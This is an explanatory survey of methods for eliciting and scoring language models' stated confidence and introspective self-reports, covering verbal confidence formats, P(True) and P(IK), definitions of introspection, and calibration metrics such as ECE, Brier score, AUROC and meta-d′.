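# Introspective Uncertainty in Language Models and How to Measure It

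## What a model's uncertainty about itself is, and what it can be compared with

A language model can say how sure it is of an answer and, if asked, describe what went on inside it while it was answering. Both kinds of statement are reports of introspective uncertainty. They matter in practice because a user who knew which answers were doubtful could check only those. Often the statement is all the user has, because users cannot see the probabilities behind the words of most commercial models, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. But models learn from text in which people often say how sure they are, so a model can write "I am 80% sure" whether or not anything in its computation corresponds to 80%. The measurements in this field are meant to test whether anything does.

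### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks one token to add to the text. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of its probability. If a model gives "St" a probability of 0.9 and then "Louis" a probability of 0.99, the log-probabilities are about −0.105 and −0.010. Their average, −0.058, corresponds to a probability of 0.94 per token, and researchers often use such an average as a confidence signal for the whole answer.

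The sampling temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, it sometimes picks less probable tokens, so the same question can get different answers. The model's answer distribution is how often each answer appears over many tries.

Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer and token to produce those scores. Anyone who runs an open model can record them, and can change them during the computation to see how that affects the output.

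Instruction tuning further trains a text predictor to be an assistant that follows requests, and it shapes how the assistant talks about itself. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before giving its final answer.

### Uncertainty about the answer and uncertainty about the process

We can check whether a model's answer is right against facts outside the model, but to check whether the model can tell what produced that answer, we need to compare its account with its activations. A model can be good at judging its answers and still fail to identify the processing behind them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that models sometimes misdescribe the mechanisms they use for calculations. Lindsey also cites a case study in which the mechanism for recognizing whether the model knows an entity appeared to run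 separately from the ones that retrieve facts about that entity. A model built that way could judge quite well whether it knows something without examining how it came up with the answer.

### Four things to compare a stated confidence with

Suppose someone asks a model which city hosted the 1904 Olympics, and it gives the correct answer, St Louis, and says it is 80% sure. We could compare that 80% with four things.

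The most obvious thing to compare a model's confidence with is whether its answer is right. A single question can't show whether 80% confidence was accurate, because the answer could be right or wrong at that level. One has to collect many answers given with 80% confidence and check whether about four in five are right. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models' answer probabilities were reasonably well calibrated in this sense on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions.

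The model's stated confidence can also be compared with its own answer distribution. Suppose we ask the model the question 100 times at a temperature above zero, and it answers St Louis 55 times, Chicago 30 times and Paris 15 times. It then stated 80% confidence in an answer it gives 55% of the time.

A third comparison is with an internal state, such as the log-probability of "St Louis" or a quantity a researcher reads from the activations. The last is with what the model does next. It may keep St Louis when asked to check its answer, switch to Chicago, or decline to answer if allowed. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) let models decline to answer on simple visual tasks. The models declined when the logits of the two choices were close, and almost all the answers they gave were correct.

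A stated confidence can pass one of these comparisons and fail the others. If a model says "80%" after every answer and is right 80% of the time, its confidence matches its overall accuracy. But because the number never changes, it cannot track the spread of answers or the activations, or predict which answers the model will later drop. If a model instead wrongly answers "Chicago" 95 times in 100 and says it is 95% sure, its confidence matches the distribution of its answers but not their accuracy.

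Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had the open model Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, state its confidence, and later judge whether its answers were correct. Log-probability and stated confidence predicted which answers were right about equally well, so the two signals would seem nearly equivalent if compared only with correctness. But stated confidence predicted the model's later judgments much better. Among the wrong answers, log-probability predicted which ones the model would reject no better than chance.

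### First-order and second-order accounts

Research on metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, in people and animals offers one explanation for why two signals might agree about correctness but differ about the model's later verdict. Animals cannot report their confidence in words, so experimenters let them bet. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield) describes an experiment in which macaques judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. On some trials, the monkey could take a smaller but certain reward instead of answering.

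A monkey that takes the sure reward on hard trials seems to know that it is unsure, but there are other possible explanations. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews them. The animal may have learned that certain stimuli lead to failure, or it may be reacting to risk or to a feeling of anxiety. It may also take the sure reward only because it isn't inclined towards any answer. To address that last possibility, experimenters had animals bet before or after the test instead of during it, and apes and macaques still bet sensibly. The paper reports a consensus that great apes and some macaques monitor some of their own cognition. It also cites the psychologist Josef Perner's concern that behaviour hardly distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it.

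In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) give a mathematical model of where confidence comes from. An observer judges whether dots are moving left (d = −1) or right (d = +1). The observer receives a noisy internal sample, X_act, from a normal distribution with mean d and variance σ², and answers "right" if the sample is above zero and "left" otherwise. Confidence, z, is the probability that this answer is correct, given the information available to the observer.

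In a first-order account that information is X_act itself, the same signal that produced the answer. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

z = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|X_act| / σ²))

With σ = 1 and a sample of 0.5, the observer answers "right" with a confidence of 0.73. Its confidence falls towards 0.5 as the sample approaches zero, but never below 0.5, because the observer would have answered "left" if the sample had favoured "left". Such an observer can never conclude that it has just made a mistake, however unsure it is.

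In a second-order account, confidence is based on its own sample, X_conf. Fleming and Daw explain the idea with two people. An actor answers a question about a display of dots. A confidence-rater gets her own noisy sample of the same dots, sees the actor's answer, and estimates the chance that it is right. The actor's noise is σ_act, the rater's is σ_conf, and ρ is the correlation between their samples. Fleming and Daw propose that one brain can evaluate its own decisions the way the rater evaluates the actor's.

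If both noise levels are 1 and the correlation ρ is 0, the actor is correct 84% of the time. A rater whose own sample is 0 has learned nothing from the dots, but should still be 84% confident in the actor's answer. If the actor says "right" and the rater's sample is −1, the rater's confidence drops to 42% and she should suspect an error. When ρ = 1 and the noise levels are equal, the two samples are identical and the model reduces to the first-order one. Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate case in which new evidence arrives after the decision and adds to X_act, which is enough for error detection too.

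The second-order model predicts that giving an answer should improve one's confidence judgement, because the answer is evidence about one's own hidden state. Fleming and Daw found this in published data on anagrams, where people told their right answers from their wrong ones better if they rated their confidence after deciding rather than before. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports a similar gain in two further experiments. The model also predicts lower overall confidence after answering, but this drop was not significant in the anagram data and appeared in only one of the two later experiments.

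Some familiar patterns do not distinguish between the accounts. For example, as evidence gets stronger, people often become more confident in their correct answers and less confident in their wrong ones, but all of Fleming and Daw's models reproduce this. Kumaran and colleagues found the same pattern in the logits of models doing visual tasks. This is good evidence that the logits carry the signal behind the decision, but it doesn't show whether a model uses that signal when it writes "80%".

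For language models, Kumaran and colleagues take the first-order account to mean that stated confidence is a readout of the answer's log-probability. On the second-order account, the model separately evaluates how well the finished answer fits the question. In their error-detection study, they compare this to recall and recognition: a person who cannot recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. The analogy with the dots is not exact, because the floor of 0.5 applies only to tasks with two options. A model choosing among many cities can give its best candidate a probability of 0.3. But under greedy decoding, each token it wrote was still the most probable at that point, so the log-probabilities alone give it no reason to prefer a different answer.

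### Definitions of introspection

Whether either route to "80%" counts as introspection depends on how the word is defined. Robert Long says in *Internal experience machines*, an annotated reading list, that there is no consensus on what it should mean for AI. Four proposals show how much the standards differ.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use the least demanding definition of introspection. A self-report counts if it is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and explain how it wrote the poem. Gemini claimed, among other things, to have read the poem aloud several times, which they attribute to mimicry of human writers. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. In the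 examples they show, it judged correctly. This report meets their definition because the temperature had shaped the sentence and the model inferred the temperature from the sentence.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The fever causes the person to report it correctly, but nobody would call this introspection, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the model must learn about its state by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

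Lindsey sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state. The description must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer because it was trained to is accurate without being grounded. The state's influence on the description must be internal, so the model must not infer its state from its own earlier output. Finally, the model must register something about the state before or while it reports it, which Lindsey calls metacognitive representation. A model would fail this last criterion if someone pushed its activations towards the word "love" and it began "I am thinking about" and then output "love", but recognized the state only after producing the word.

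Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) give two necessary conditions for introspection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* One is privileged access, by which they mean that the report depends on internal states that the input alone would not reveal. The other is second-order computation, which means that the report comes from a representation about another representation, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". They argue that privileged access is not enough because everything a model does runs on its activations, including tasks that no one calls introspection, such as classifying the sentiment of a review.

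Four possible origins of "80% sure" fare differently under three of these definitions:

| Where the "80%" came from | Comșa and Shanahan's causal definition | Lindsey's four criteria | Singh and colleagues' two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia answers in the training text often carry such a phrase | Fails | Fails grounding | Fails privileged access |
| The model wrote out ten answers and eight said St Louis | Passes | Fails internality | Fails privileged access |
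| The number follows the log-probability directly | Passes | Fails metacognitive representation | Fails second-order computation |
| The model evaluated its finished answer separately | Passes | Undecided | Undecided |

Singh and colleagues set the most demanding criteria, though Lindsey's are nearly as strict. Lindsey's grounding and internality criteria together cover much of what Singh and colleagues mean by privileged access, and his metacognitive representation resembles their second-order computation. They differ more over evidence. Lindsey accepts indirect evidence, reasoning that a model that correctly says it notices an unexpected thought must first have registered something about its state. Singh and colleagues answer that a crude detector could produce the same report whenever activity in the network was unusually high. They want experiments in which the two explanations predict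 different reports and, ultimately, evidence from the mechanism itself. They admit they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

The last row of the table is undecided because Fleming and Daw use a weaker definition of "second-order" than Singh and colleagues do. Fleming and Daw's model requires only that confidence draw on partly separate evidence, and the rater could equally be judging another person. A language model that rereads "St Louis" and judges it a poor fit for the question meets that standard, but it might judge an answer someone else had written in exactly the same way. Singh and colleagues require the evaluation to be about how the model itself arrived at "St Louis".

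## Asking a model how sure it is

Language models seldom say how confident they are unless someone asks, and the way of asking changes the reply. Someone who wants to know how sure a model is that St Louis hosted the 1904 Olympics must choose what form the confidence rating should take, whether to ask for it before or after the model answers, and whether to request both the answer and the rating in the same prompt.

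### Numbers, labels, token probabilities and hedges

The most common request is for a number from 0 to 100. A prompt might read:

> Which city hosted the 1904 Olympics? Give your answer, then the probability that it is right, as a whole number from 0 (certainly wrong) to 100 (certainly right). Write "Answer:" and "Confidence:" on separate lines.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works with any model that accepts text, and the reply can be used directly in a calculation. Small details of wording matter. In pilot runs for *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), about 8% of replies contained decimals or ranges such as "85–90" when the prompt did not require a whole number.

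A labelled scale offers phrases instead:

> You answered "St Louis" when asked which city hosted the 1904 Olympics. How likely is that answer to be right? Choose one: very unlikely (0–20%), unlikely (20–40%), about even (40–60%), likely (60–80%), very likely (80–100%). Reply with the label only.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten such labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Printing the probability range next to each label defines words like "likely", and the model cannot default to a number it overuses. But the scale is coarse, so answers that should get 91% and 99% receive the same label.

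Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, collected confidence ratings as both labels and numbers for the same answers from four models on two question sets. Kumaran compared the two formats by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Neither format was clearly better. Labels scored between 0.53 and 0.65, and numbers between 0.51 and 0.68. The probabilities the models gave to their chosen options scored higher, at 0.62 to 0.80.

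A researcher can also ask the model whether an answer is true and read the probability of the token "True". This gives a fine-grained value even when the model would write "True" every time, but it works only when the token probabilities are visible.

Finally, a model may hedge in prose, as in "I think it was St Louis". Hedges need no special prompt and are what users normally see, but someone has to decide how much confidence "I think" expresses. They may also carry little information. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examines 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models and finds that admissions of uncertainty often had no relation to whether the answer was right. In other cases, they tended to accompany wrong answers, as an informative hedge should.

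### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) presented two measures that shaped much of the later work. The Anthropic team mainly tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters that had been trained to predict text but not instruction-tuned.

P(True) is about a particular answer. The model first answers a question. A second prompt then shows the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The confidence is the probability the model gives to "True":

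P(True) = P("True" | question, proposed answer, prompt)

P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but reasonably calibrated with 20 examples. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less so for long answers such as computer code. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than its answers in general.

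Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than at judging their own. They also point out that a model usually cannot tell whether it or someone else wrote the text it is given. A model can therefore give a good P(True) without knowing how it produced the answer.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the chance that it will answer correctly. The team added a small extra output to the network and trained the whole model to predict this chance. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained that question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the best prediction was 0.67.

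After the largest model was trained on trivia, its P(IK) separated trivia questions it could usually answer from those it could not, with an AUROC of 0.86. P(IK) generalized well to arithmetic (0.93) but poorly to guessing the last word of a passage (0.61) and writing Python functions (0.69). Training on all four tasks raised the last two scores to 0.85 and 0.88. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document that contained the answer.

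A model can have a high P(IK) without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with an example. If a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a number at random, it will be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be high even if it can't tell which numbers are composite. P(IK) might also measure how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what this particular model knows.

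*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports early experiments that asked the model to write P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, as a percentage in steps of ten. These brought no major gains, and the paper instead used an extra output added to the network. Written ratings are now the usual method, partly because they work without access to the network.

Most models people use today have also had further training on human feedback. Kadavath and colleagues found that this training made the probabilities of multiple-choice options look badly calibrated, but that dividing the logits by 2.5 largely corrected this. The division turns a 95% to 5% preference between two options into about 76% to 24%. They warned that heavier training might cause distortions that this kind of adjustment couldn't fix.

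Researchers now use P(True) mainly as a baseline. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) lists it among "conventional" methods and applies it to responses that include written reasoning. Researchers still ask the question behind P(IK) when they prompt a model to rate its confidence before it starts work.

### Before or after the answer

*CALIBER* (2026) emphasises that a model's confidence ratings before and after it answers measure different things. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 60% of its attempts. Before an attempt, a good rating is 60%. Afterwards, the rating should be high if the attempt was correct and low if it failed. The early rating does not separate correct attempts from failed ones, but it takes little compute, and a system can use it to decide whether to search for information or pass the question to a stronger model.

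In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) compared confidence ratings given before and after solving a problem, using GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 trivia questions, 500 maths problems and 400 logic puzzles. Kale first told the model to rate its chances without solving the problem. The model then solved it with written reasoning, and in a third prompt Kale showed it the result and asked for a new rating. The table gives the AUROC and the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a lower ECE is better.

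| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

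Confidence ratings given after the answer were usually better than those given before it, but most of the AUROC gains were within the margin of error. The one clear gain was Claude's on maths, where its rating before answering was no better than chance. On logic puzzles, Claude's calibration was clearly worse after answering.

The results broadly agree with Fleming and Daw's prediction that giving an answer improves confidence judgements, but here the model could also reread pages of its own working.

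### One prompt or two

A model can rate its confidence after answering, either in the same reply or in response to a separate prompt. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) calls these one-stage and two-stage elicitation. One-stage elicitation takes less compute, but the prompt already includes the request for a rating when the model answers, so the request might change the answer.

In a two-stage design, the model answers before it is asked how confident it is. Researchers can also put someone else's answer in the second prompt to see whether the model rates it differently. Kumaran and Kale both asked for confidence in a separate prompt, whereas Dai and Wang asked for the answer and the confidence rating together.

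In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) started with a single prompt, but some models rarely assessed their confidence while reasoning. The team inserted a sentence to make them do so, which required a second round of generation. For a fair comparison, they also tried two rounds with non-reasoning models, and the reasoning models were still better calibrated.

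### The written number or the expected value

A model that writes "95" has also given some probability to other digits, which the written number doesn't show. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3-32B judged whether film-review sentences were positive or negative. It used only eight confidence values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%.

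Their remedy is to average over the digits the model could have written. If x₁ is the tens digit and x₂ the units digit, the expected confidence, in percent, is

Σ 10d · P(x₁ = d) + Σ d · P(x₂ = d), with d running from 0 to 9.

Suppose the model gives the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8. The tens digit then contributes 63 + 24 = 87 to the expected confidence. If the units digit has an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0, it contributes another 4. The expected confidence is 91%, although the model would probably write "95".

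The formula wrongly treats the two digits as independent. A model may prefer different units digits after an 8 than after a 9. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept the error because the tens digit matters most. A scale with single-token ratings avoids the problem. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes one from 0 to 9, with the probabilities of the ten digits rescaled to add up to 1. The exact average is then the sum of each rating multiplied by its probability.

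Using the expected value hardly changed calibration in these tests, and it raised the average AUROC across four datasets only from 0.661 to 0.670. Its advantage is that it allows finer thresholds than written numbers do. To get at least 98% accuracy on the film reviews, a user had to discard 39.7% of the model's judgements with written numbers, but only 28.1% with expected values.

If the token probabilities are unavailable, one can ask the model several times and average its written ratings. Averaging four ratings did about as well overall as computing the expected value, but took four times as much compute.

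### How the scale shapes the rating

Dai and Wang tested whether the range of a confidence scale matters. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions. The prompts differed only in the range of permitted ratings, and the lowest and highest ratings always meant "no confidence at all" and "absolute certainty".

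On the usual 0 to 100 scale, each model's three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of the questions, but was right on only 79% of those.

The researchers then added a seventh model and tried scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20 and 50. They scored the ratings mainly by the M-ratio, which is meant to measure how much of the available information about correctness the ratings capture, with 1 as the ideal. The 0 to 20 scale did best for all seven models, and 0 to 5 did worst. GPT-5.2's M-ratio rose from 0.92 on the 0 to 100 scale to 0.95 on the 0 to 20 scale, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 0.82 to 0.89.

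Part of this pattern may come from the scoring. A rating counted as high if it was above 90% or 95% of the scale's range, so on the 0 to 5 and 0 to 10 scales only the top rating could count as high. But ECE does not use that cut-off, and it was also lowest on the 0 to 20 scale for the six main models. A 0 to 20 scale therefore seems a sensible default, though the gain is small compared with the differences between models.

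Raising the bottom of the scale made the ratings worse. When 60 meant "no confidence at all", GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69. The models kept their ratings near 100 instead of spreading them over the new range. When the scale ran from 0 to 73, at least 71% of each model's ratings were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, the smallest of the six main models gave ratings well outside the range in 21% of its replies.

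This suggests that models partly reproduce numbers that are common in text, regardless of the meaning the instructions give them. The token probabilities are also consistent with this. Llama 4 Maverick put 92% of the probability on multiples of five on the 0 to 100 scale, compared with 67% on the 0 to 20 scale.

### Detecting a collapsed scale

In an extreme case, the ratings hardly vary. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence as a number on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, more than 98% of its ratings were 100. All four models in that comparison got fewer than half of the questions right. Kumaran left these numeric ratings out of the analysis, but the labelled scale still gave usable ratings for the same answers.

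A score computed from such ratings would be a poor measure of the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions correctly and rates 98% of its answers at 100. Even if every lower rating went to a wrong answer, its AUROC could not exceed 0.52. Because nearly all the ratings are the same, the score can't show whether the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, though a reader who saw only the score might conclude that it can't.

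A few checks on the raw replies catch this before any scoring:

- Count the replies that contain no valid rating or one outside the range.
- Count the distinct values, and work out what share of replies the most common one and the top three account for.
- Compute the entropy of the ratings, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of replies with each value. Ratings spread evenly over 0 to 100 have an entropy of 6.66 bits. Dai and Wang's models had between 0.95 and 1.88. If 98% of ratings are 100 and the rest are all 95, the entropy is 0.14.
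- Plot the ratings of right and wrong answers separately, and check how often the model is right when it gives its favourite value.

The last check is needed because a model that is almost always right should almost always give high ratings. There is no agreed threshold for a collapse. But if one value dominates among both right and wrong answers, the next step is to try labels, a 0 to 20 scale or expected values, and then repeat the checks.

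A model with a collapsed confidence scale may still have information about its uncertainty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence failed a validity screen in every case, while the entropy of the model's logits separated right from wrong answers substantially better. The paper describes this as a failure to read out a signal inside the network.

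### Reasoning before the rating

Letting a model reason first can improve its confidence ratings considerably. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) controlled how long DeepSeek-R1-32B reasoned before answering 270 questions and rating its confidence. They added "Wait," if the model tried to stop early and cut it off when it reached the limit. The AUROC of its ratings rose from 0.56 without any reasoning to 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of it. The model's confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while its confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%.

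On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%, so better answers cannot explain all of the gain in AUROC.

Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has to write out alternative answers before it can judge how many there are, because it has no direct access to its own uncertainty. To test this, they gave DeepSeek's reasoning to a different model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it predict DeepSeek's answers. When the reasoning was long, the spread of these predictions identified DeepSeek's wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's own ratings did (0.84 against 0.85).

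So the written reasoning contains enough information to produce ratings of that quality. But the two measures had a correlation of only 0.57, so DeepSeek's ratings did not simply copy what the other model found in the text. When a model gives poor ratings without reasoning first, the cause could also be the kind of readout failure just described.

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. However, the paper's tables show identical results on every dataset for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. This looks like a copying error, so the evidence may come from only five models.

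In their most useful experiment, they removed parts of a DeepSeek model's reasoning and asked it to rate its confidence in its answers again. On trivia, its ECE was 0.042 with the full reasoning, 0.063 without the passage about confidence, and 0.161 without the passages where the model explored alternatives or changed course. Considering other answers therefore seems to matter more than thinking about confidence. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of such reasoning.

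More reasoning does not always improve a model's confidence estimates. Yoon and colleagues found that adding "Wait," to reasoning that was already complete did not necessarily help. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident with longer reasoning. But its task was to guess how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to published statements, rather than to rate its own answers.

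In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate its confidence in its own answers to 47 trick questions. They argue that long reasoning can make a model overconfident, but the expected calibration error (ECE) they report fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with the most. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every reasoning length. These results can't both be true of the same replies, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

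Kale's result for Claude on logic puzzles is better evidence that ratings can get worse after reasoning, although Kale did not vary the length of the reasoning. Models also still tend to give high ratings after reasoning. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per maths question from three open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the ratings were below 0.5, and ratings clustered at high values even when the answer was wrong.

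## Scoring stated confidence against correct answers

After a model has answered a set of questions and rated its confidence in each answer, a researcher can mark the answers right or wrong and compare the ratings with the marks. Four scores are commonly used for this comparison. They can rank the same models differently, so anyone who uses one to choose a model needs to know what it measures.

In the formulas below, N is the number of answers, cᵢ is the confidence in answer i on a scale from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

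### The four scores

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc_b is the share of them that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. A model gets a low ECE if its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level it uses. A model can therefore get a low ECE by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, even though it then rates no answer higher than any other.

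The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and confident mistakes raise it the most. A wrong answer rated at 95% adds 0.90 to the sum of squared errors, while one rated at 60% adds 0.36. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected penalty for a rating of c is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest when c equals p. A model therefore does best on average by stating the true chance, which is why some researchers also use the Brier score as a training reward. But the score depends on accuracy too. A model that always states its overall accuracy, a, scores a(1 − a), so it can improve its score by answering more questions correctly, even if its ratings become no more informative.

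AUROC, the chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one, counts ties as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence ratings. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who rates every right answer at 100% and every wrong one at 99%. The AUROC is a perfect 1, although the ratings of the wrong answers are far too high.

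Accuracy after abstention is closest to how people would use the ratings. The researcher ranks the answers by confidence, keeps the top fraction k, which is called the coverage, and discards the rest:

Acc(k) = (right answers among the kN most confident) / kN

Acc(k) is higher when a model knows the answers and when it ranks them well. The gain, Acc(k) − Acc(1), measures how much the ranking contributes. It cannot exceed 1 − Acc(1), so a model that starts at 95% accuracy can gain at most five percentage points.

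### Two models compared

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes two imaginary models that different scores rank in opposite orders. Suppose each gives 100 answers. Model A rates its confidence in every answer at 90% and gets 90 right. Model B gets 80 right and rates those at 95% and its 20 wrong answers at 60%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.16 |
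| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.074 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy at 50% coverage | 90% | 100% |

All of A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is (90 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9²) / 100 = 0.09. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. If we keep half of its answers, we have to pick them at random, so on average 90% of those will be right.

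B's answers fall into two bins, one with 95% confidence and 100% accuracy, and the other with 60% confidence and 0% accuracy. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, and its Brier score is (80 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.074. B gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one.

B's ECE also depends on where the researcher sets the bin boundaries. With only two bins, 0–50% and 50–100%, all of B's ratings would fall in the upper bin. Its average confidence is 88% and its accuracy is 80%, so its ECE would be just 0.08. Within a single bin, B's underconfidence about its right answers partly cancels out its overconfidence about its wrong ones.

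A is the better model by ECE. But suppose a user has time to check only 20 of the 100 answers. A's ratings don't help the user choose which ones, so the user checks 20 at random and finds, on average, two of the ten mistakes. With B, the user checks the 20 answers rated at 60% and finds all ten.

B's miscalibration is also easy to repair. After seeing some marked answers, the user learns that "95%" from this model means right and "60%" means wrong, and can read the ratings as 100% and 0% from then on. Nobody can repair A's ratings in this way, because they are the same for right and wrong answers. The standard decomposition of the Brier score makes the difference explicit:

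Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. Resolution is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy, a. Uncertainty is a(1 − a). A's score is 0 − 0 + 0.09 = 0.09, and B's is 0.074 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.074. B's ratings completely separate right answers from wrong ones, so its remaining score is all calibration error, which relabelling each confidence level with its observed accuracy would eliminate.

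A is still better for users who can't check any answers, because it gives them ten more correct ones, and for users who only want to know how many mistakes to expect, because its 90% is accurate.

### Allowing for the difficulty of the task

Model B's ratings are more informative by AUROC, but AUROC can mislead when the questions are harder for one model than for the other, or when the tasks differ in difficulty. For example, when Fleming and Daw's first-order observer of moving dots gets a noisier sample, it makes more mistakes and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well, even though it still makes the best possible use of the sample.

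Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, measures performance on the first task by d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of rightward trials on which the observer says "right", and F is the share of leftward trials on which it does. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An observer with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 has a d′ of about 2, so its samples from the two kinds of trial average about two standard deviations apart. If this observer uses its sample perfectly when it rates its confidence, its AUROC is about 0.80. If the noise doubles, d′ falls to 1, and an observer that still uses its sample perfectly has an AUROC of about 0.66. A researcher who compared only the AUROCs might wrongly conclude that the noisier observer was worse at judging itself.

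Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings actually observed. The researcher counts how often each rating accompanies right and wrong answers, and then fits the value of meta-d′ that makes those counts most likely. Because meta-d′ and d′ are in the same units, one can divide them:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information behind the answers, and 0.7 means that some of it was lost. The ratio can also exceed 1 if more information arrives between the answer and the rating. This would be unsurprising on Fleming and Daw's second-order account, in which confidence draws on partly separate evidence.

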